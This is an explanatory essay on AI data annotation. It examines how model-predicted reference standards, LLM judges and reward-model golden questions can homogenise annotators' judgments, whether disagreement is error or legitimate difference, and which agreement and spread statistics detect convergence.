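# Homogenisation of human judgment when annotators are trained toward a model's predictions

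## How people label data for AI, and how a model's prediction becomes the standard

Data annotation means attaching labels to pictures, recordings, texts or chatbot answers so that an AI system can learn from them or its makers can test it. An annotator is paid to label, rate or compare these items. A label is the judgment the annotator records for one item, such as a category, a score or a preference between two answers. The industry is large and runs through several layers of subcontracting. SOMO, a Dutch research centre, counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI, and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediary firms (cited in Arends, 2026, *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*).

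Annotators seldom rely only on their own judgment, because their employers train and test them against a reference standard, the set of answers that counts as correct. People have usually written those answers, but a model can also supply them, either by judging the items itself or by predicting what people would say about them. Annotators who learn, qualify and earn by matching this model-predicted standard may come to judge alike. That may be an improvement, since the differences that disappear may have been mistakes. Homogenisation is the less welcome case, in which labels converge and some of the lost differences in judgment were legitimate.

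### One answer, from instructions to dataset

An annotator might have to label a chatbot's answer as harmful or harmless. For example, a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the chatbot lists them and names the gas they give off.

Before annotators see the cleaner question, someone has to write down what "harmful" means, including whether any dangerous information counts or only information that goes beyond the warning on the bottle. On Meta's internal labelling platform, researchers on the model team draft the guidelines and scoring rubrics, according to *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024). Annotators, often employed by outside vendors, do most of the labelling, and auditors (experienced annotators with extra training and better pay) check it. Such guidelines can be long. Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results run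 to more than 170 pages, according to *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023).

Annotators are then trained, often very little. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) describe the common practice: annotators get a PDF of instructions, with no feedback or chance to ask questions, and start live work at once. They recommend that annotators first pass a "Gold Set", where "gold" means labels that belong to the reference standard. According to *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), requesters also use gold labels to train workers, correct them in real time, and give less weight to unreliable workers or drop their labels.

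A certification is a test that an annotator must pass to get or keep work. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes one used to recruit people to mark passages in machine-written text. Of the 230 people who took it, 50 were invited to the main work and 45 accepted. Passing required an F1 score above 0.5, where F1 combines the share of a person's marks that were right with the share of the right passages that the person found. On twelve texts that all seven of the project's own annotators marked, their average F1 agreement with one another was 0.444. Certification is older and stricter in educational testing, where ETS's *Fair, unbiased and accurate scoring* requires raters to pass a test every time they score.

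The cleaner answer now goes to several certified annotators. Eckman and colleagues put the usual number at about three per item. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used five, who worked independently, and kept a label if at least three chose it. If three annotators call the answer harmless and two call it harmful, a majority vote records "harmless". The other two labels are lost unless someone also keeps the label distribution, which is the share of annotators who gave each label. Asking more people costs more money, and *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) treats the number of raters per item and the number of items as a trade-off.

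The item can then be used as training data, an example from which a chatbot or a safety filter learns. Alternatively, developers can keep it out of training as test data and score a model against the majority label, which they treat as the correct answer.

Projects may keep checking annotators while they work. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, Khan's engineering post for the medical AI company Qure.ai, describes a project in which three annotators transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Each batch of 30 recordings includes three that doctors, administrators or the most senior annotator have already done, and nobody tells the annotator which three. Khan preferred these hidden answer keys to measuring agreement among annotators, because three people who mishear a muffled word the same way will agree on the wrong answer.

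Chatbot makers put many of these labels to use through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and pick the better one. A separate model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score $r$ that reproduces their choices. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set out a standard assumption behind it, the Bradley–Terry model:

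$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The reward model is built to forecast which answers people will prefer. Equal scores predict an even split among annotators, and a gap of 2 predicts that about 88% will prefer the higher-scoring answer. In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

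A language model can also replace the human annotator. In this arrangement, called model as judge, the model receives the item, the guidelines and the rubric, and returns a grade. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a rule for when the replacement is justified. The test leaves out each human annotator in turn and checks whether the model or that person comes closer to the other annotators' labels. If the model comes closer in at least half of these comparisons, its use is justified. Some developers go further and train chatbots directly on a model's preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

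### Where the right answer comes from

A reference standard can rest on a checkable fact, an expert panel, a crowd majority or a model. Whether two cleaners give off a toxic gas when mixed is a matter of chemistry, but a panel of safety specialists, a majority of five annotators or a language model has to decide whether a chatbot should tell a stranger so. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) already treats the model as one ordinary option among several. Its advice on building a gold set covers objective information such as a book's author or genre, expert labels that follow a codebook, and labels that a strong language model drafts and people then verify.

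A standard that comes from a model can be the model's own verdict on whether an answer is harmful, or its forecast of what most adults would say about that answer. The two can differ: a model that its developers tuned for caution might call the answer harmful while predicting that four in five people would call it harmless. Anyone can check the forecast by asking the people it is about, but checking the verdict requires some other authority on what counts as harm.

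Meta's judge, a Llama 3 model, gives verdicts on annotators' work by grading it against a written rubric, whereas Microsoft's Bing search engine uses a model's forecasts of searchers' judgments. Thomas and colleagues collected real searchers' feedback on their own searches, about 2.5 million pairs of better and worse results, and chose the model and prompt whose labels agreed with it best. The published prompts, which come from a parallel experiment on a public test collection, call for a relevance score, but the output is a forecast because Microsoft selected the version that predicted searchers' feedback well.

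Even an accurate prediction hides disagreement when a firm uses it as the correct answer. If a model correctly predicts that 60% of people will call an item harmless, and the firm records "harmless" as the right answer, the other 40% will be marked wrong for giving their honest opinion.

### Why firms want a model to supply it

Companies use models to label data mainly because models are cheaper and faster than people. Thomas and colleagues published Microsoft's own comparison of models with the typical crowd worker, which measured accuracy as agreement with the people who made the searches.

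| Labeller | Accuracy | Waiting time | Throughput | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | hours to days | 1/100 | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | hours to days | 1/15 | 5 times |
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | hours | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | minutes to hours | 10 times | 1/20 |

On these figures, the model was more accurate than the best crowd workers at a hundredth of their cost. Thomas and colleagues say the comparison depends on Microsoft's contracts and training, and it dates from the time of GPT-4. But the results were good enough for Bing, which has used language models alongside expert labellers for most of its offline metrics since late 2022. Microsoft had the model take over the labelling and did not train annotators toward the model's answers. Each week, people relabel a sample of the model's output to check it.

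The other attraction of using a model is its consistency. Thomas and colleagues cite a study by Scholer and colleagues in which assessors who saw a document a second time repeated their first label only 52% of the time. A model at a fixed setting will mostly repeat its labels, but they change when its instructions are reworded. When Thomas and colleagues rephrased one prompt in 42 ways, agreement with expert assessors ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and nothing in the wording showed which version would do well. A firm that takes a model's answers as its standard would therefore have had a different standard if it had phrased the prompt differently.

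The incentive reverses when the client is paying for human judgment. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their work for using AI to do it. The ban also covers the people who audit them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes one guideline for reviewers from Cox's report: "Do not use AI detection tools, or AI yourself." This is good evidence that a leading developer wants some of its labels free of model influence. However, it concerns what annotators and reviewers may consult, and doesn't show who or what wrote the answers in the tests they had to pass.

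### Four points at which a model's answer can reach annotators

The best-documented way for a model's prediction to become the standard is for annotators to see it as a suggestion on their screens. In one of Meta's trials, Wang and colleagues gave 23 of 46 professional annotators an interface in which a small Llama model had already ticked the labels it predicted for comments on social media posts, with a confidence score beside each label. Over 1,187 comments, the suggestions cut handling time by about three seconds per comment, or 12%. Accuracy, measured against auditors' labels, barely changed (96.3% without the model, 96.5% with it). These annotators worked for vendors on a production platform, so the practice exists in industry as well as in academic experiments.

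A model's predictions can also become the standard through feedback, though there is less evidence for this. The Meta platform includes a judge model that grades each piece of work, explains the grade and returns weak work to the annotator for correction and "learning purposes". The grade is labelled "LLM QA", so the annotator can see that it came from a model. To test the judge, Wang and colleagues had 17 researchers review its grades for 397 responses on four criteria, and the researchers gave the same four grades in 79.55% of cases. In the remaining fifth, an annotator who learned from the judge would have learned at least one grade that the researchers disagreed with. The trial did not measure whether annotators changed their judgments in response to the feedback. The judge gives this feedback on live work. Using a model's answers to teach newcomers before they start would be a small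 step further, which is plausible but not documented.

Monitoring with penalties uses much the same tools. Meta's platform combines an annotation's grades into a weighted score. For example, grades of 3 out of 5 for helpfulness, 2 for truthfulness and 5 for harmlessness, weighted at 30%, 30% and 40%, give a score of 70%. If the score falls below a threshold set by the researchers, the system marks the work "REDO" and keeps it out of the dataset. The scores are also used to track each annotator's performance. The judge model can issue these marks in place of a human auditor. Meta therefore has a working design in which a model sets the standard and work that falls short gets a mild penalty, though Wang and colleagues do not say how widely Meta applies it.

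Liu and colleagues, who work at Imperial College London and Meta, propose paying annotators a base wage plus a bonus if they do well enough on hidden "golden questions". A reward model picks those questions by choosing the pairs of answers where its predicted preference is furthest from an even split. No human has labelled the pairs at that stage, so the model's prediction in effect becomes the answer key too, unless experts review it, which Liu and colleagues suggest as an option. This selection rule removes much of the danger in the 60–40 example, because closely divided items never become test questions. Some keys can still contradict the human label, since on most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded human preference in more than 90%, but not all, of the tenth of cases where it was most confident. They tested the questions on 90 people recruited through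 the online platform Prolific, and perfect scores separated accurate from inaccurate annotators better than the usual attention checks did. This is a research proposal with a small trial, and no firm has publicly reported paying annotators this way.

The standard in Qure.ai's system comes partly from people and partly from a model. People wrote the reference translation, and annotators' translations must score 90% against it on COMET, a neural network that estimates whether two texts mean the same thing.

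A model's answers would matter most in the key of the certification test, because an annotator who disagrees with the key never gets the work. No public account shows a labelling firm certifying people against a model-written key, but this is weak evidence that none does, since firms have little reason to publish where their keys come from. Models do already screen applicants in other ways. Bianet, a Turkish news outlet, reports that applicants to platforms such as Mercor and Outlier face a video interview with an AI avatar that assesses their technical depth and manner of speaking, though it does not compare their labels with a key. The gold set that a language model drafts and people verify comes closer. In the *Methodological Guide*, this set is meant for evaluating other models, but the same file could serve unchanged as an entrance test. The people who verify it see the model's answer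 before forming a view, so they too are labelling with a suggestion on the screen.

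## Which disagreements between annotators are errors

A project that scores annotators against a reference standard records every mismatch as the annotator's mistake. Many are mistakes, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button or someone who skimmed the guidelines takes "harmful" to mean "rude". An error in this sense is a label the annotator would withdraw after rechecking it against the guidelines and the facts. But careful annotators can also disagree because an item supports several readings, or because their different values and experience lead them to judge the same reading differently.

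Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort whole tasks along a similar scale. They treat disagreement as noise and try to remove it when the task is to count how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document, but keep it as information when the task is to identify sexist language. Image classification falls in between. The scale helps in planning a project, but firms score annotators item by item, and one item can produce all three kinds of disagreement.

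### A tumour, a sarcastic post and an insult

Two radiologists look at the same scan, and only one marks a tumour. As Sibony says in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, when two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong, and a biopsy can show which. But if the image is too blurred to decide the matter, a careful radiologist can be wrong about the patient without having misread the scan. If the form asks whether to call the patient back, the answer also depends on how the radiologist weighs a missed cancer against a needless biopsy.

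Suppose someone posts, "Sure, ban all the immigrants, that'll fix the trains." The post calls for a ban if it is meant literally, and mocks the people who want one if it is sarcastic. The rest of the thread would often show which the author meant, so some of the ambiguity exists only because the project showed annotators the post without its thread. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, report that annotators usually get little context, and cite a survey of crowd workers in which more than half wanted more. Even annotators who all recognise the sarcasm may disagree about whether repeating a hostile slogan to mock it does harm.

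Suppose a gay man greets a friend online with a slur that some gay people use among themselves as a term of affection, and four of five annotators label the post hateful. If those four don't know about this usage, the majority is wrong. Fleisig and colleagues describe how the annotator who does know it then looks biased, because that annotator's label is furthest from the average. They distinguish this statistical bias from prejudice against a group, which in such a case may be reflected in the average. Annotators who know the usage may still disagree, though, because some gay men object to the word whoever says it.

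Error is hardest to separate from legitimate difference when annotators' experience also gives them relevant knowledge. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of Venezuelan image labellers whose "errors" arose because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. A practical way to separate the two is to look at what would end the disagreement. Some disputes end once annotators see a biopsy result, reread the rules or read the rest of the thread. Disagreement that remains among people who have all the relevant information is difficult to call error.

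### The argument for removing disagreement

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, make the best-known case for reducing disagreement. They define noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical", and they start from the fairness argument that the outcome of a case shouldn't depend on who happened to judge it. An earlier article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, also called *Noise*, describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm, received very different quotes and took the business to a competitor.

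The economist John Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, objects that many judgments have no single correct answer. A prison sentence serves deterrence, retribution and reform, and keeps the offender from offending again. Two judges who weigh these aims differently can pass different sentences without either being mistaken. The reply is that a defendant gets one sentence from one judge, so it is unfair for the sentence to depend on which judge that is, even if both sentences are defensible. In their own summary of *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein accept that much of the variation reflects judges' values, but still count it as a problem where people expect consistency.

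That reply is convincing for prison sentences but only partly applies to annotation. A dataset can hold five people's labels for the same post, and then it doesn't matter which of them saw it first. The outcome does depend on who happens to judge the post when a project buys only one label per item, or when a moderation system has to remove the post or leave it up.

The argument also depends on the variation being large. In one study that Sibony and Sunstein cite, the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. In the McKinsey interview, Sibony describes an investment firm whose analysts valued the same company from the same accounts, and any two valuations differed by 44% on average. Some of the evidence in *Noise* is open to doubt. *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, endorses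 Sood's complaint that the book's recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of an often weak literature.

Psychometrics, the science of measuring people's abilities and attitudes through tests, gives separate support from annotation itself. Its specialists have long known that some examiners mark harshly and that others avoid the ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, looked for the same habits in 15 trained raters who had scored summaries of news articles for OpenAI from 1 to 7. Their model estimates the odds that rater $j$ gives summary $n$ a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on criterion $i$:

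$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_{jk}$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the summary, $\delta_i$ the strictness of the criterion, $\rho_j$ the harshness of the rater and $\tau_{jk}$ that rater's reluctance to move up to score $k$. All else being equal, a rater whose $\rho$ is 1 higher than another's has about 2.7 times lower odds of giving a 6 rather than a 5. Three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback overtook both the human-written summaries and the trained model that had led on raw averages. The new ranking is less certain than the finding about raters, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had to fit the rating model to each system separately.

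The remaining premise is that variation between judges counts as error, so that removing it improves the result. If a true value exists, and one measures error by squaring each miss and taking the average, then

$$\text{average squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{noise}^2$$

where bias is how far the judges' average lies from the truth and noise is the spread around that average. Suppose sales turn out to be 10. Forecasters who said 8 and 12 have no bias and an average squared error of 4. Forecasters who both said 12 have no noise, and their average squared error is also 4. Less noise means less error only if bias doesn't grow in its place, which matters a good deal when annotators converge because a model gave all of them the same answer.

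Kay also disputes this premise. He sees no reason to give special weight to the judges' average sentence, which minimises error only because the book defines error as squared distance from the mean. If three judges give sentences of 2, 3 and 10 years, the mean of 5 minimises the total squared distance, but the median of 3 minimises the total absolute distance. A defender of the book can answer that in forecasting and diagnosis the truth becomes known later, so we can check whether averaging helped. No such check exists for the in-group insult. Correcting for harshness has the same limit. An annotator's constant habit of scoring one point low is no evidence of which summary is better, but an annotator who seems harsh when judging whether a post is hateful may just draw the line in a different place.

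The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* quotes Kahneman as saying, "Noise is the variability where you don't want it." His argument against noise therefore applies only once someone has decided which variation is unwanted, and in annotation the client usually decides. The argument also doesn't recommend making annotators alike by any available means. In the McKinsey interview, Sibony's main remedy is to collect independent judgments and then average them, and he warns that if the boss gives her inflation forecast first, everyone else will drift toward it. Averaging cancels much of the error when five people err independently, but none of it when all five have borrowed the same wrong answer.

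### The argument against a single correct label

Perspectivists, as Fleisig and colleagues describe them, treat differences between annotators as a source of information. They start by observing that competent people disagree even on tasks that look factual, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a given picture of a bird counts as a "bird". In a study that Fleisig and colleagues cite, responses to such language tasks varied so much between people that models fitted to individual annotators performed better.

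Loose instructions might explain the disagreement, and tighter instructions or a simpler form do raise agreement. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) contrasts two hate-speech datasets with published kappas of 0.982 and 0.19, and notes that yes-or-no questions typically produce more agreement than complex schemes. But annotators can agree on labels that don't capture what the task was meant to measure. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who tried so hard to code television violence consistently that their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result the coders agreed on but few viewers would have accepted.

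Perspectivists also hold that lived experience can be a form of expertise. If the gay annotator knows what the slur means in context, then there is a correct label for its meaning, and the project should hire people who know it. But informed annotators can still disagree about whether the post should stay up, and in those cases Fleisig and colleagues' claim that there is sometimes no ground truth seems hard to avoid.

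If so, a majority vote loses meaningful information. One study cited by Fleisig and colleagues found that majority labels agreed disproportionately often with those of white annotators. A platform must still decide whether to remove each post, but it can keep the distribution of labels and set its rule for acting afterwards, for example by hiding any post that at least 30% of annotators call hateful. Fleisig and colleagues concede, however, that researchers still lack good ways to score a model's single output except by comparing it with the majority label.

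A more damaging worry is that respect for disagreement protects careless work, since someone who clicks at random also produces minority opinions. Fleisig and colleagues accept that perspectivist methods will see limited use until projects can control quality without discarding disagreement. They point to hidden test items on which nobody could reasonably disagree, and to checks on how long annotators take and whether they answer similar questions consistently. Perspectivism gives a reason to keep some disagreement, but deciding how much to keep requires measurement.

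### How much of the variation belongs to the person

Suppose an annotator called Anna rates posts for offensiveness. She may be harsher than her colleagues on everything, or harsher only on posts about religion, or harsh on Friday because she is tired. *Noise* calls these level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. In symbols, her rating of item $i$ on occasion $t$ is

$$y_{ijt}=\mu+a_i+b_j+c_{ij}+e_{ijt}$$

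where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ belongs to the item, $b_j$ to annotator $j$ in general, $c_{ij}$ to that annotator's reaction to that item, and $e_{ijt}$ to the occasion. With a single label from Anna on each post, nobody can separate $c$ from $e$. She has to judge the same thing more than once, or at least something very similar.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) comes close to this design. Three annotators each rated the emojis that a range of language models had produced for the same sentences, so every annotator gave several ratings per sentence. General differences between annotators accounted for 29.1% of the variance and their reactions to particular sentences for another 22.9%, so about half of the variance depended on who was rating. The sentence accounted for 7.3%, and 32.6% was residual noise. On a related measure, the choice of language model, which the benchmark was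 meant to compare, accounted for 0.7% of the variation. Removing one annotator changed the top-ranked model in two of three cases.

Three people are too few to show how large the personal share usually is. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which offers a statistical framework for splitting labels in this way, warns that a large interaction between people doesn't by itself prove that they have different legitimate views. For example, Anna's harshness about religion could come from a conviction or from a misread guideline.

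People who label the same material months apart often disagree with themselves. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries stayed fairly stable, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 between runs, but the kappa for the functions was only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had devised the scheme, so unfamiliarity cannot be the reason. In two of the myths, the start of a function moved one step earlier or later from one reading to the next about twice as often as chance would predict. That looks more like competing readings of a gradual story than lapses of attention, although Shvets noticed the pattern before designing the test for it, and the evidence comes from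 one reader.

Together with the search assessors who often changed their labels on a second look, this suggests that a good part of ordinary disagreement would occur even if one person gave all the labels. Individual annotators can still be told apart, however. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. The researchers removed as much of each item's own content as they could, then trained a classifier to guess which of the four had produced an annotation. It was right 57.3% of the time from one annotation, against 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 annotations.

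A personal pattern that is nearly invisible in one label can thus be clear across fifty. The classifier detected some differences in writing style, since one annotator wrote longer explanations and another used words like "might" more often. But the labels also differed, with one of the four annotators choosing "neutral" more often than the others.

Findings conflict on whether age, gender or politics accounts for these patterns. If they did, a firm could preserve the variety by recruiting a balanced pool. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, tested a questionnaire on 170 annotators of hate speech and found that age and personality, among other traits, were related to their labels. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed larger datasets with a model that gives every annotator a personal baseline, so that a few harsh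 annotators who happen to be old aren't mistaken for an effect of age. In two of the datasets, one with 262 annotators rating offensiveness and one with 1,385 rating hate speech, no trait had a clear effect of its own.

Annotators' traits mattered in combination with the content they rated. In the offensiveness data, hateful words had little effect on younger annotators' ratings and a larger effect on older annotators' ratings. Maurer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic, and posts in African American English as more toxic, than other annotators did. Their statistical method shrinks small effects toward zero, so it could have hidden weak influences of age or gender. Even so, the results suggest that a firm could keep the same mix of ages, genders and races and still lose most of the differences between its annotators.

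### Judging a fact and judging a violation

Annotators also give different labels when the question changes, even if the answers should logically match. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and rules for an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of crowd workers said whether each feature was present in an item, without knowing about the code. If a worker ticked at least one feature, the researchers recorded a violation. Another group read the code and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, with 20 workers per item in each group.

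The workers who judged whether the rule was broken found fewer violations than those who judged the facts. The share of workers whose answers amounted to a violation differed by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 20 for meals and pets. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the fact-judging group disagreed with the rest of that group, it was significant for 63%.

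Balagopalan and colleagues then tested whether the gap arose because the rule group knew more about the setting. They told a third group of fact-judges that, for example, the clothes were for an office or school, and the gap remained. It also made no significant difference whether workers gave their verdict before or after listing the features, or whether the question asked about "compliance" or "violation". Vagueness cannot explain the gap either. If people merely disagreed about what counts as a short skirt, the same share should have called it short in both groups.

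They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. Saying that a skirt breaks the dress code, unlike just calling it short, may get its wearer into trouble. The experiment didn't test this motive directly, and all the participants came from one crowdsourcing platform and judged fictional rules. Still, models trained on the factual answers predicted people's verdicts less accurately than models trained on the verdicts themselves, and they found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels would cause.

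These workers were in different groups and answered different questions, so neither group's labels are errors. A firm could still easily treat them as errors. Suppose it sets its standard by having a model detect banned features and apply the rule mechanically. An annotator who gives borderline cases the benefit of the doubt will score badly against that standard, and training will teach the annotator to be stricter. Agreement will rise, but the labels will move further from what people think when asked whether the rule was broken.

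### When convergence becomes homogenisation

Disagreements can be checked for errors by giving the dissenting annotators the rule, the missing context and any independent facts, then asking them again without showing them the model's answer. Any labels they withdraw were errors. This is better than checking only whether annotators give the same label each time, because someone can misread a rule in the same way every day, and a careful person can waver over a sarcastic post when both readings are reasonable.

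Convergence counts as homogenisation when it removes labels that annotators would still give on their own if they read carefully and knew the rule and the relevant facts. The same training can both correct errors and homogenise. Suppose six of ten annotators call the in-group insult hateful, and all ten do after training toward a model's answer. If one of the four dissenters had skipped half the post and the other three had understood it, the training corrected one error but also removed three judgments that were not errors.

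## How to measure whether annotators have converged

Suppose a large pool of annotators labels chatbot answers as harmful or harmless, each working alone. Before training, 60% of them call any given answer harmful. After training toward a model's answers, 90% do. Some of the standard statistics rise sharply, some fall and some stay the same, so a project that reports only one could miss the change.

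### How often two annotators agree

The simplest statistic is pairwise agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen annotators give an item the same label. If $n$ annotators label item $i$, and $n_{ic}$ of them choose label $c$, then

$$P_i=\frac{\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

In a large pool this comes close to the sum of the squared shares. Before training, two annotators both choose "harmful" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and both choose "harmless" with probability 0.4 × 0.4, so pairwise agreement is 0.52. After training it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. (For a panel of exactly ten people the figures are 0.47 and 0.80, because nobody forms a pair with themselves.)

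Two annotators would sometimes agree even if neither looked at the item. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=\sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement across all items, and $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of items to which the first and second annotators give label $c$. Fleiss' kappa extends this to larger groups by using each label's overall share across the group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong.

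In the example, kappa is zero both before and after training. Two annotators who each call 60% of the items harmful would agree 52% of the time by chance, and that is how often they do agree. At 90%, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 82%. Kappa measures whether annotators agree on individual items more often than chance would predict, and they don't when every item has the same split. If every annotator called the same 60% of the items harmful and the other 40% harmless, the overall share would still be 60%, but kappa would be 1.

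Kappa can fall while labels converge. Suppose that before training, 80% of annotators call each item in one half of the set harmful, and 20% call each item in the other half harmful. Pairwise agreement is 0.68, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.36. If 90% of annotators call each item harmful after training, pairwise agreement and chance agreement both rise to 0.82, so kappa drops to zero. A manager who looked only at kappa would conclude that the annotators had become less consistent.

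Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

In this formula, $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between annotators and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For categories, the disagreement between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it can be the squared difference, so that the gap between a 6 and a 7 counts for less than the gap between a 1 and a 7. Alpha also works when some annotators have skipped some items, which is normal in large projects. Like kappa, however, it can stay the same when annotators converge. In the example, observed and expected disagreement are both 0.48 before training and both 0.18 afterwards, so alpha is zero each time.

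Real data can also combine high raw agreement with a low kappa. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators per language sorted 100 items into two categories. For one language, all three agreed on 84% of the items and average pairwise agreement was 0.89, yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 0.86, which is high because more than nine in ten labels fell into one category.

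Gwet's AC1 instead estimates chance agreement, with two categories, as $P_e=2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the overall share of one category, so the estimate shrinks as the labels become lopsided. For the language with a kappa of 0.25, AC1 was 0.88. In the worked example, AC1 rises from 0.08 to 0.78, so it reflects the change. But it can also be high when annotators have only learned that nearly everything is harmful and can't tell one item from another. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, James (2026) recommends reporting an agreement coefficient together with a measure of how widely the labels are spread.

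Correlation is a poor measure of convergence because it ignores consistent gaps between annotators' scores. If Anna scores three posts 1, 2 and 3 while Ben scores them 3, 4 and 5, their correlation is perfect although they never agree, and it stays perfect if training closes the gap. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, the correlation between each pair of the three annotators was 0.17 or 0.18. Their average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, and alpha, which accounts for such gaps, was 0.014.

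### How widely the labels are spread

Entropy measures how evenly an item's labels are divided. If $p_c$ is the share of annotators who choose label $c$, then

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

With two possible labels, entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when everyone agrees. In the example, entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.47 bits. The majority label is "harmful" both times, so anyone given only majority labels would see two identical datasets.

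Estimating entropy accurately takes more labels per item than most projects buy. On a binary label, three annotators can only agree completely (0 bits) or split two to one (0.92 bits). If the whole pool of annotators would split 60–40 on every item, three of them will agree by chance on 28% of items, so the average measured entropy is 0.66 bits instead of the pool's 0.97. If the pool would split 90–10, the average is 0.25 instead of 0.47. The drop in entropy between the two cases is still visible, but only if the project collects the same number of labels per item both times. A project that used five annotators per item before training and three afterwards would record some convergence even if nobody had changed.

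Entropy also gives no direction, since it is the same when 90% of annotators choose "harmful" as when 90% choose "harmless". For that one has to compare the two label distributions, $P$ before training and $Q$ after it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does this by mixing them equally and measuring how much the mixture's entropy exceeds their average entropy:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

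The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two label distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 bit if they have no label in common. It is 0.09 bits when annotators move from 60% "harmful" to 90% "harmful", and 0.21 bits when they move from 60% "harmful" to 90% "harmless", though entropy falls by the same amount in both cases. Researchers can also use it to compare trained with untrained annotators, or a pool of annotators with the split that a model predicted for them.

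A small average divergence for the whole pool can hide a poor fit to some annotators. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how 172 annotators would divide over whether a chatbot's replies were safe. The model trained on all the labels had an average divergence of 0.105 from each conversation's label distribution. For the tenth of annotators it fitted worst, the average divergence from their individual labels was 0.479. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because each person gives one label while the model predicts a distribution. Even so, a firm that compares only pool averages can't tell whose judgments are no longer represented.

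### Which differences have disappeared

The statistics so far describe labels, and they would look the same whether training had made annotators more careful or had removed their personal views. The model of Anna's ratings in the previous section separates these possibilities. The variances of its four parts are $\sigma_a^2$ (item), $\sigma_b^2$ (annotator), $\sigma_c^2$ (annotator's reaction to the item) and $\sigma_e^2$ (occasion). The intraclass correlation is the share of the total that comes from the items:

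$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

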